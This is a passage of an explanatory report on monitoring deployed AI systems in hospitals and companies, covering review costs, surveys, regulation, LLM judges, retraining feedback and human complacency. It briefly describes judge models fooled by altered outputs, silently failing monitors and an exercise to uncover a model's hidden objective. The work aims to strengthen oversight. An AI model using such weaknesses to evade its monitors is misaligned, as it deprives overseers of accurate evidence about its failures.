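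The cost hardly depends on how many people use the system. A company with 10,000 conversations a month would still need about 2,600 reviews to establish the same monthly bound. It would pay €6.50 per conversation, compared with 7.5 cents for the company with a million. This puts small organisations at a great disadvantage, even if they are just as careful.

Reviewers find more failures when they focus on conversations where failures are more likely. Suppose 2% of conversations concern medicines, and these contain 80% of the dangerous answers. If 0.1% of all conversations contain a dangerous answer, then 4% of those about medicines do, so reviewing 100 of them would find about four. Reviewing 100 random conversations would most likely find none. The company still needs some random reviews, because the other 20% of dangerous answers are in conversations about other subjects.

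### Which hospitals check their models

The best evidence on capacity comes from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) used the survey's 2023 data and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, as Healthcare Dive reported. The study's evaluation figures cover only these hospitals, according to MedTech Dive. Of them, 61% had checked their models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias. Checks were more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, had built their own models or belonged to a larger group.

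*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), from ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, uses the same survey. It reports that, for 2023, 63% of hospitals with predictive AI had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and 44% had done so for bias. Including hospitals that had checked only some or a few models raises these figures to 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias. The widely reported finding that fewer than half of hospitals check for bias therefore probably refers to hospitals that checked all or most of their models.

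By 2024, the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. The survey also asked for the first time about evaluation or monitoring after launch, which 58% did for all or most models. Hospitals differed widely.

| Hospitals that check all or most models, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
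| Part of a group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |

Belonging to a group matters more than a hospital's size. This fits the arithmetic above, because a group can pay for one evaluation and use it in 20 hospitals. The gap widened between 2023 and 2024, as the share of hospitals checking accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among group members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

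Some of the advantage may come from the wording of the survey question. The question covered evaluation with data "from your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes if its group had tested the model on patients from all its hospitals together. A failure that affected only the small hospital would hardly change the average result.

The survey also doesn't measure how good the checks are. A hospital that looked at its model once after launch may give the same answer as one that checks outcomes every day. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, yet 18% of respondents didn't know how many of their hospital's models had been evaluated after launch. Only about 3% said that none had been. About half of the hospitals didn't respond, and ONC could correct for this only by weighting the answers by characteristics such as size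 and ownership.

The survey also does not establish that lack of money causes the gaps, and more money would help with only some of the possible causes. Nong and colleagues suggest that some hospitals skip evaluation because of its cost or a lack of technical skill, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. They also suggest that hospitals may underestimate the potential harm, have no financial incentive to evaluate, or believe that nobody requires it.

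Richwine and colleagues used 2025 survey data to show how quickly hospitals are adding AI tools, but their paper gives no monitoring rates. Published monitoring budgets are even harder to find. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes weekly reviews and dashboards at one American health system, UW Health. It warns that hospitals that treat monitoring as ordinary IT overhead may not notice when staff neglect other services to do it.

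### Workload outside hospitals

An earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues found that most models in live use had no monitoring. According to Naveed and colleagues' summary, teams that did monitor their models mostly watched inputs and outputs. Their problems included lacking established practices, having to build their own tools, and struggling to choose metrics.

By contrast, 77% of the 91 practitioners in the 2025 survey said they monitored their systems. This doesn't prove that practice has improved. A practitioner who monitors only one of five models can truthfully say yes. People who agree to answer a survey about monitoring may also be more interested in it than most practitioners.

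Respondents to the 2025 survey mentioned spending time on investigating false alarms, learning new tools, adapting them, connecting them to existing systems and labelling data. One complained of a lack of ready-made tools for small systems. Much of this work has to be done before monitoring finds any faults, so a team with a short deadline can easily postpone it.

### Hiring and incentives

Even with enough money, finding staff takes time. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues struggled to hire experts and train existing employees. One described waiting months for a new colleague to start, or for approval of studies that were exempt from the usual rules on research with people. Without experts, an organisation may not know which measurements it lacks. One participant warned that this leads to "blind spots and overconfidence".

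The organisation that pays for monitoring may also not be the one that benefits most. Suppose monitoring the hospital's model costs €88,000 a year and prevents €300,000 of harm. If patients bear most of that harm, and the hospital would lose only €50,000 in compensation and extra treatment, monitoring makes the hospital €38,000 worse off, so a manager who looks only at the hospital's accounts would cut it.

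Vendors have a similar problem. Workshop participants said that customers won't pay for monitoring as an extra feature unless they want it. Participants also saw few incentives to report incidents, and some organisations have reasons to keep embarrassing information private. A vendor that monitors carefully and publishes every fault may appear worse than a competitor that doesn't check for faults.

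Hospitals can assign responsibility for monitoring in several ways, and any of them can work, but only if the people responsible have time set aside for it. ONC found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI made more than one person or group accountable for evaluating it, most often a special committee (66%) and heads of departments (60%). IHI, a US health care quality organisation, describes hospitals that give each model a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist. A surgical society's white paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, recommends a chief health AI officer to oversee all of a hospital's tools.

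### What developers and deployers can't see

ONC reports that 80% of US hospitals with predictive AI use models from the company that supplies their electronic records. In these cases, the hospital and the company each have information that the other lacks.

| The developer knows | The deployer knows |
|---|---|
| What data it used for training | Which people the model now serves |
| When and how it changed the model | What happened to them |
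| What other customers have reported | Whether staff follow the model's advice |

If a model's sensitivity falls after an update, the hospital sees more missed patients but may not know the model changed, and the developer who updated it doesn't see the patients. Developers of general-purpose language models know even less, because a deployer can build almost anything with one. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that these developers don't know how their models are used unless deployers monitor use and share what they learn.

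Even skilled investigators can fail without enough access. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but a hospital that can see only a model's scores has similarly limited access.

Contracts and trade secrets often keep developers from revealing details of their models. Privacy law and promises to customers restrict what deployers can send back to developers, because logs may contain personal data. Both may also fear that the information will help somebody sue them.

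By sharing results, hospitals could detect some faults much sooner. As calculated earlier, the hospital needs 109 deteriorating patients from a minority group to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, which takes five and a half months. Ten similar hospitals together would have 109 such patients in about 16 days. For each group, they could send the developer only the number of patients who deteriorated and the number of those the model flagged. These counts would reveal much less than patient records, though very small groups would still need protection. Each hospital should also keep checking its own figures, because if a broken data feed reduced sensitivity from 80% to 50% in one hospital, the combined figure would fall only to 77%.

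Workshop participants said that employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts and devices. Their employer has no record of this use, and the developer may not know that the work concerns patients or customers.

#### Unannounced updates

When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can change it without announcing the change or needing the deployer to do anything, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Workshop participants found it hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before using them.

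An update makes old monitoring results less useful. If the company has reviewed 3,000 conversations and the developer then replaces the model, those reviews don't bound the new model's failure rate. If the company doesn't know about the update, it may combine reviews of both versions and trust a failure rate that isn't accurate for either.

A deployer can detect many updates by keeping a fixed set of test cases. Suppose the hospital sends the same 200 invented patient records to its model every night. A simple prediction model should return exactly the same scores, so any difference means something has changed. If an update alters the scores of 5% of such records, the test will almost certainly detect it. If it alters only 1%, the test has a 13% chance of missing it. Language models can give different answers to the same question even without an update, so the deployer would have to repeat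 each question and compare the patterns of answers. The test can show that the model has changed, but not whether it has become worse.

A contract can require the developer to announce updates, describe them and keep the old version available for a while. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a small hospital will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

#### Open-weight models

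Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run the model. A deployer who does this decides when the model changes, can go back to the old version, and can keep private conversations on its own machines.

When a model is open-weight, the deployer must do all the monitoring. The developer doesn't see how people use the model or what goes wrong, and may not know whom to warn if it finds a fault. One workshop participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". People can also retrain them for purposes the developer forbids. A participant gave the example of generating child sexual abuse material, and said many organisations don't monitor for this.

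### What the law requires

Several laws and official rules now assign monitoring duties. The table summarises those most relevant here. (The AI Act's "providers" are, roughly, developers.)

| Rule | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Monitor use according to the provider's instructions, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs they control for at least six months |
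| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Test and regularly review "high-impact" AI for problems |
| US medical device reporting rules | Manufacturers and hospitals | Report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused |

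The EU duties are not yet in full effect. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amended Act moves the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as deciding who is creditworthy, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices.

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for such systems, including monitoring, and must stop using any that don't comply unless a senior official grants a written waiver.

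The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices that use AI before they go on sale. A manufacturer can ask it to approve a plan for later changes in advance. According to *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, such a plan specifies the lowest acceptable performance and what would trigger retraining. The guide also describes FDA guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which was still a draft in early 2025. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use, but this request created no new duty. US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from device regulation.

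### Whether legal duties bring resources

None of these rules provides money for monitoring. M-25-21 can require an agency to review its systems, but only Congress can give the agency more money. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that many federal agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms. An agency in this position can hire people, take staff from other work, seek a waiver or stop using the system. It may also write a monitoring plan without having enough staff time to carry it out.

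Article 26 comes closest to requiring resources, because deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could ask a hospital who these people are and how many hours they have for oversight. Article 72 mainly requires the provider to have a working system and a plan, and a regulator can inspect the plan much more easily than the quality of the monitoring.

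Article 72 of the Act lets providers use data from deployers, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant", but neither clearly obliges a hospital to send outcomes to the developer every month. The hospital and the developer would still have to agree on this in their contract.

A duty to report incidents works only if somebody notices them. When the sensitivity of the hospital's model falls from 80% to 60%, each of the 100 extra misses a month looks like an ordinary miss. The fault is visible only in the monthly total, so nobody can report it unless somebody calculates that total. A hospital with poor monitoring may therefore report fewer incidents than one with good monitoring.

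Experience with a New York City law suggests how weak a legal duty to audit can be. Since 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools, and outsiders can't check. In medicine, the review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that even written plans are uncommon.

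Still, a legal duty can help the people who want to monitor. A data scientist who asks for €88,000 has a better argument if the hospital could otherwise face a fine or have to withdraw the model. Some hospitals may also skip evaluation because they believe nobody requires it, and a clear duty would change that without any new money. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggests that policymakers consider requiring medical AI vendors to provide ways of monitoring their products after deployment. This would spread the cost over all of a vendor's customers, which would help independent hospitals most. But the vendor would be checking its own product, so hospitals would still need to confirm some of the results.

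### Monitoring in proportion to risk

An organisation that can't monitor everything well should put most of its effort where failures would do the most harm. Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to a system's risks, and IHI reports that many health organisations are starting to sort their AI tools into risk tiers. Suppose the hospital has 1,700 hours a year to monitor its nine models.

| Tier | Models | Hours for each | Total hours |
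|---|---|---|---|
| High, such as predicting deterioration | 2 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Medium, such as drafting discharge summaries | 3 | 120 | 360 |
| Low, such as predicting missed appointments | 4 | 35 | 140 |

Dividing the hours equally would give each model 189, too few for regular outcome checks on the dangerous ones. With 600 hours, the hospital can complete the 300 hours of outcome checks from the first table, the audit, the monthly reviews and the software maintenance. That leaves 78 hours for alerts, so the hospital would have to set stricter thresholds or investigate only the most important alerts.

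For a low-risk model, 35 hours is enough for 100 reviews and a look at complaints. If the reviews find no serious failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. For a model that handles 2,000 appointments a month, that is at most about 60 badly handled bookings a month, which staff can probably correct. A possible failure rate of 3% would be far too high for a model that recommends drug doses.

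The main weakness of this approach is that the hospital must judge the risks before it has much evidence. A seemingly harmless scheduling model may make poor patients wait longer for care if it wrongly predicts that they will miss appointments and double-books them. With only 35 hours, the hospital might not find out. A model's use can also change. Staff may start using discharge summaries to choose treatments, although the hospital rated the tool assuming that a doctor would check every summary. The hospital should review each tier at least once a year and whenever a model's use changes, and keep some random checks even for low-risk models.

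A hospital can also save staff time by checking some measures less often than others. *Evaluation and Monitoring* suggests a weekly or monthly check of how often staff reject a model's advice, a quarterly check of calibration, and a yearly check of some outcomes. Rejections are easy to count and may reveal a problem early. Yearly outcome checks would be too slow for the deterioration model, which could miss more than a thousand extra patients before the next check.

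If the hospital has too few hours to monitor even the highest tier, it can stop using some models. Withdrawing a scheduling tool that saves little time may free enough hours to monitor the deterioration model properly. Withdrawing the deterioration model is a harder choice, because an unmonitored model may still be better than none. In the earlier example where staff acted on its flags, it spared 200 patients a month. A small independent hospital that gave up such a model because it didn't have 882 hours a year to monitor it could do more harm than good. It should first look for a minimum level of monitoring that takes fewer hours, such as reading 25 random records a month, sharing the work with other hospitals, or having the vendor compute the figures and checking a sample of them.

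## Treating monitoring as automated

A hospital that can't spare the staff to monitor its models has a reason to leave the job to software. Software can do much of the work, some of it better than people can. Problems start when managers assume it can do all of the work and cut the hours that people need for the rest.

### The case for automation

If a company's chatbot has a million conversations a month, reading them all at 15 minutes each would take 250,000 hours, the work of nearly 1,800 full-time staff. A guardrail also has to check each answer before the user sees it, which leaves no time for a person to review it. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring at scale. Software also applies the same rule to every record, no matter how many it has already checked.

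In the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues, 47% of respondents used automated monitoring, 19% monitored by hand, 9% relied on feedback from users and 2% combined these methods. Only 77% monitored at all, and about three in five of them used automation. The paper calls this a preference, but respondents were asked which techniques they used. Some of those who monitored by hand said they had found no suitable tool, especially for generative AI and specialised fields. When asked what future tools should improve, respondents most often chose the automatic setup of monitors.

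### Which stages run without people

The literature review by Naveed and colleagues records how far its sources automate each of the six stages of monitoring.

| Stage | Mostly done by software | People do or share the work |
|---|---|---|
| Define | None | Choosing metrics and data rules, setting baselines and thresholds |
| Observe | Intercepting requests and responses | Adding code that records signals, tracing requests |
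| Detect | Statistical tests, distance measures, rules, grading by language models | Few tasks |
| Notify | Alerts | Reports, dashboards |
| Analyse | None | Reading logs, investigating subgroups, tracing causes, reviewing outputs |
| Respond | Guardrails, some retraining | Other retraining |

Most sources in the review combine manual, partly automated and fully automated techniques, and 16 of the 94 report the continuing need for manual work as a challenge. The right amount of automation depends on how serious a failure would be and how much judgement the task needs, so the review doesn't treat more automation as a sign of maturity.

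Even the automated responses usually only carry out an action that somebody chose in advance, whatever caused the problem. For example, a guardrail can block answers containing account numbers, but it doesn't show why the chatbot has started to print them.

### Monitors find what they were built to find

A bank's monitoring software might check its chatbot for insults, personal data and forbidden investment advice. If the chatbot starts recommending a savings account that the bank closed last year, all three checks will still pass and the dashboard will show no failures. A year without alerts would therefore be evidence only about the three kinds of failure that the software checks for.

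The bank could instead have a language model read each answer and report anything that looks wrong. This can catch more kinds of error, but the language model can't spot the closed account unless somebody gives it a current list of products. Naveed and colleagues describe detecting previously unseen failures as an open problem.

The problem is worse for AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every sequence of steps an agent might follow, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Testing many-step behaviour thoroughly also costs more than most deployers can afford.

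An organisation therefore needs some evidence that doesn't depend on its own specification, such as complaints, staff remarks or a random sample of outputs. User complaints were the first sign of trouble in both series of faults at Anthropic described earlier.

### Using one model to judge another

One of the most common detection techniques in the Monash-led review is model as judge, in which a language model grades another model's outputs. A judge can assess free text, which a fixed rule handles badly, and it costs much less than a human reader. But when failures are rare, even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false flags.

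Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% grades 10,000 chatbot answers, of which 50 are failures.

| | Failures | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 543 flags, about 8%, are correct. If the company used the share of flagged answers as its failure rate, it would report 5.4% when the true rate is 0.5%.

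The equation used earlier to estimate how many patients deteriorate can also correct for the judge's errors. If f is the share of answers flagged, solving it for the true failure rate p gives

p = (f + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.0543 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 0.5%, which is correct.

The correction works only if the company knows the judge's error rates precisely. The table shows the effect of assuming a specificity of 95% when the true figure is one point higher or lower. The chatbot produces 50 failures in each case.

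| True specificity | Answers flagged | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 443 | −0.7% |
| 95% | 543 | 0.5% |
| 94% | 642 | 1.7% |

An error of one percentage point in the false-flag rate more than triples the estimated number of failures or makes it negative. Good answers outnumber failures by 199 to 1, so one extra point of false flags adds about 100 flags, twice the number of real failures.

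The company would measure specificity by having people label some good answers and counting how many the judge flags. With 500 labelled answers, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 points, which is far too wide. Estimating the failure rate to within 0.2 points would take about 63,000 labelled good answers, so it would be less work to read all 10,000 answers without the judge. The correction is much more useful when failures are common. If 20% of answers failed, the same one-point mistake about specificity would give an estimate of 21%.

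When failures are rare, the company can get more from the judge by using it to choose which answers people read. Reviewers could read all 543 flagged answers and find the 45 failures among them. They could then read a random 500 of the unflagged answers. If they find no failures there, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of unflagged answers are failures. The overall failure rate is then between about 0.45% and 1%, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes. If reviewers instead read the same number of answers chosen at random, they would find only about five failures.

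#### How reliable judges are

Published measurements suggest that a judge's error rates can change by much more than one point. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) tested models that judge whether other models' outputs are safe. Changing the style of the outputs raised the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. When the researchers altered outputs to fool the judges, some judges classified every harmful one as safe.

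A sensitivity measured on one kind of text may therefore not apply to another. If the chatbot's developer gives it a chattier style, the company should measure the judge's sensitivity again, even if the judge hasn't changed.

There is less evidence from live use. Naveed and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that researchers have only weakly evaluated how reliable language-model judges are across models, subjects and changing conditions, and how well they agree with users and experts. They recommend comparing judges with human assessments over time and reporting both kinds of error.

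Reporting both matters because a single agreement figure can mislead. In the example, the judge agrees with the truth on about 95% of answers. A judge that passed every answer would agree on 99.5% but find no failures.

#### Shared blind spots

A judge model may also miss the most important failures because it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. Suppose a chatbot and its judge both learned from texts that give an outdated dose for a drug. If the chatbot recommends that dose, the judge will probably mark the answer correct.

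In the example of 50 failures, suppose 20 are careless slips and 30 come from outdated information that both models learned. If the judge catches 19 of the slips and six of the other failures, its sensitivity is 25 out of 50, or 50%. If the company had tested the judge only on slips, it would expect 95%.

Adding a second judge helps less than expected because language models often make the same mistakes. If two judges each miss 10% of failures, both will miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but the second adds nothing if they miss the same failures. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar among models from the same developer, but larger and more accurate models had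 highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

A judge from another developer is still a sensible choice. Giving the judge a trusted source, such as the hospital's current list of doses, should help more, because the judge can then compare the answer with something outside its training. To find out whether this worked, the company has to test the judge on failures that people discovered without it.

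### Monitors that break unnoticed

Monitoring software can fail silently too, and the failure often looks like an improvement. Suppose a time limit cuts off the judge before it finishes the longest 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations, and the software records a conversation as fine unless the judge reports a problem. If those 1,000 conversations contain 20 of the 50 failures, the judge catches 27 failures instead of 45. Total flags fall by only 12%, from 543 to 476, and a manager may conclude that the chatbot has improved.

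A hospital's drift test can break when a password changes. If the program then keeps reading the same old copy of the patient data every night, the chart of input drift will be flat whether or not current patient data has changed.

Changes in the monitor can also cause false alarms. If the judge's developer releases an update that lowers its specificity from 95% to 94%, the company will see about 100 more flags a month, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

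Simple safeguards catch the most obvious of these faults. The software can compare the number of outputs with the number of completed checks, record a check that didn't finish as missing instead of passed, and raise an alert when data stop changing. These safeguards wouldn't detect a judge that grades every conversation but grades them badly.

Many organisations have no routine for finding such faults. The open problems that Naveed and colleagues list include testing monitors systematically, updating them when the model changes, and retiring old ones without leaving gaps. They recommend rechecking thresholds on later data, which covers part of this work, but someone needs time to do it.

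### Automatic retraining

Software can also retrain a model automatically, every month or whenever the model's measured performance drops. This can correct for drift if the new labels record what happened, but the model may have influenced those labels.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam et al., 2022) describes how a model's errors corrupt the labels in later data, so that each update reinforces the errors. Eventually the model may learn to predict its own earlier outputs instead of the true outcomes.

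Suppose a hospital records a disease only when a doctor diagnoses it. Doctors diagnose every case that a model flags and some that it misses, and the hospital retrains the model on these diagnoses. For simplicity, assume each new model flags 80% of the kinds of case recorded in its training data and none of the other kinds.

The first model flags 80 of 100 cases. If doctors find half of the other 20, the hospital records 90 cases, and the next model flags 80% of those, or 72. The unrecorded cases make measured sensitivity too high, as in the earlier example of unequal testing. For the first model, it is 89% instead of 80%. The table continues the process and adds a second hospital where doctors find only a fifth of the missed cases.

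| Times retrained | True sensitivity, doctors find half | Measured | True sensitivity, doctors find a fifth | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 89% | 80% | 95% |
| 1 | 72% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 69% | 82% | 59% | 88% |
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 54% | 85% |

After three rounds, the second hospital's model misses nearly half of all cases, but the dashboard shows a sensitivity of 85%, so an alarm set at 80% would never go off. The hospital where doctors find fewer missed cases has better measured figures, even though its model is worse. A real model would probably decline more slowly, because unrecorded cases usually share some features with recorded ones.

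Retraining can make a model worse even when every label is correct, because successful treatment changes the outcomes the model learns from. Vaid and colleagues simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems. With sensitivity held at 90%, a model that predicts death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. The loss depended on assumptions about how often staff followed the model and how well treatment worked, so the range is not a forecast for any particular hospital. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues lists changes caused by retraining as an unsolved problem for monitoring without timely labels.

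A hospital can protect itself by keeping a test set of patients whom doctors examined for the disease whether or not the model had flagged them. Before each new version goes live, software can compare it with the old version on this set and stop the release if the new version does worse. Doctors have to add new patients from time to time to keep the set current.

### People stop checking

In the table, the decline was worse where doctors found fewer of the missed cases themselves. Researchers have long studied why people find fewer problems once a machine appears to be checking for them.

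In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty of supervising automatic equipment such as industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to handle whatever the machine can't. According to the summary in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), people keep the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while their skill at it declines. Bainbridge added that even motivated people can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. And people can't check each decision as it is made if a computer decides faster than they can. Alarms don't remove the problem, because somebody still has to notice when they fail.

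*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews later experiments and attributes automation complacency to how people divide their attention. When people have several tasks at once, they give less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. This happened with experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice from a machine or overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning.

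People can perform worse with a machine's help than without it if they become complacent. Suppose nurses working alone identify 70% of deteriorating patients, and a model identifies 60%. If the nurses stayed attentive and found 70% of the patients the model missed, together they would identify 88%. If the nurses relaxed and found only 10% of the missed patients, the total would be 64%, less than the nurses achieved alone.

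Relaxing oversight can be reasonable. If a coding tool is right 99% of the time and each mistake found saves five hours, a check saves three minutes on average. If the check takes ten minutes, a programmer who skips it is making good use of her own time. But she may be overlooking the harm a missed mistake would do to customers.

#### Recent studies of people who oversee AI

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 programmers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Reviewers decide whether a proposed change is added to the software. As the programmers gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The rise tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date, and approvals of code written by people fell over the same period.

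This is consistent with complacency, but the reviewers might also have learned which changes they could safely approve, or how to get better code from the agents. Telling these explanations apart would require counting the faults in the approved code.

Experiments can do this because the researchers know where the faults are. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Each participant saw three kinds of result: correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, and code that visibly failed them. The researchers recorded eye movements, pulse and every action on the screen, and asked participants how confident they were.

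Participants readily spotted the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed hidden defects, even when they were highly confident. Many checked the code with general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. A manager therefore couldn't judge whether review works by measuring how much time reviewers spend or how sure they feel. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one person said that an invented article in an AI's answer "snapped me out of it".

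Better displays may not solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking records of an agent's work. Participants using an existing display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries, missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and were more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

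Some evidence suggests, however, that experts are less prone to automation bias when they work in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them problems they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias had experts doing tasks from their own field. Where such experts did show bias, it was much weaker.

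A nurse who knows her patients may therefore resist bad advice better than an online worker who is paid per task and doesn't know them. But the programmers in *Habituation at the Gate* were doing real reviews, and their scrutiny seems to have declined as they gained experience, so an expert who does well in a one-hour experiment may do worse after a year on the job.

### Adding a human

When automation looks risky, the usual remedy is to require a person to approve or supervise it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) divides oversight of a running system into monitoring it for failures and intervening when something goes wrong. Both require expertise, and intervening also requires authority.

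Organisations already depend heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems by Pan and colleagues, which found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The same paper cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks. An organisation therefore can't tell from a system's accuracy how much human review it will need, and as the previous section showed, reviewers' time is expensive.

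Ben Green (2022) makes a more fundamental criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He concludes that the policies can do harm. A promise of human oversight makes a faulty or controversial system seem acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without dealing with its faults. If something then goes wrong, the official who approved the decision is easy to blame.

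Suppose a vendor sells a hospital a model that misses 40% of deteriorating patients, and the contract says that nurses remain responsible for every decision. Managers who would have rejected the model without this clause may accept it. If the nurses find only 10% of the patients the model misses, the nurses and model together identify 64% of deteriorating patients, down from the 70% that nurses identified before the hospital bought the model.

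A hospital that already has the model has good reason to keep the nurses, since 64% with their oversight is better than the model's 60% alone. But that improvement doesn't justify buying the model. Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review that case.

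The newer experiments support Green's first claim when faults are hidden but count against it when they are visible. The survey of automation-bias studies suggests that experts deserve more credit than he gives them. But his proposal doesn't depend on people always failing. A hospital can measure how many of the model's mistakes its own nurses catch and use the result to decide whether their approval counts as a safeguard.

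### Auditing the monitor

An organisation can test its monitors, human or automatic, with two methods that catch different problems. It can read a random sample of what the monitors passed, or plant faults and check whether the monitors find them.

A random audit can reveal kinds of failure that nobody anticipated, but it finds rare failures slowly. In the example of the judge, the 9,457 unflagged answers contain five failures, so a random sample of 500 will most likely contain none. If the judge's sensitivity dropped to 50%, the unflagged answers would contain 25 failures, and a sample of 500 would still have a 27% chance of missing them all. One month's audit could easily miss a serious decline, though several months of audits together would probably reveal it.

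Planting faults gives a much faster answer. Suppose the company adds 100 known bad answers to the month's work. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% would flag 83 or fewer of them only about 2% of the time, but it would almost certainly flag that few if its sensitivity had fallen to 70%. By planting a few faults every night, the company would also learn within a day if the judge had stopped working.

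But planted faults test only for failures that somebody thought of, and people tend to invent obvious ones. The company can make planted faults more realistic by reusing past failures, particularly those found through complaints or random audits. It also has to keep planted answers away from real users and out of the failure statistics.

The same method can be used to test human reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends showing artificial failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses to the people who approve agents' actions, and measuring how many they catch. It also recommends tracking how fast reviewers approve requests and how often they override them, and limiting each reviewer's workload. The paper doesn't report a trial of these proposals.

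A manager should be cautious with the results for one person. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted faults, her true detection rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Results for a whole team over several months are more reliable, and are better used to adjust the workload than to punish anyone. Planted faults may also help reviewers stay alert, because reviewers find faults more often.

Neither kind of audit helps if nobody can act on the result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that reviewers need the power to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools and reverse pending actions. A reviewer who can only approve requests has no good option when she notices the whole system is misbehaving.

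People should also keep control of thresholds. If software automatically adjusts a threshold to hold the number of alerts steady, a real rise in failures will make the monitoring less sensitive. Naveed and colleagues suggest that software propose thresholds and that system owners and domain experts approve them after checking them against outcomes or expert judgement.

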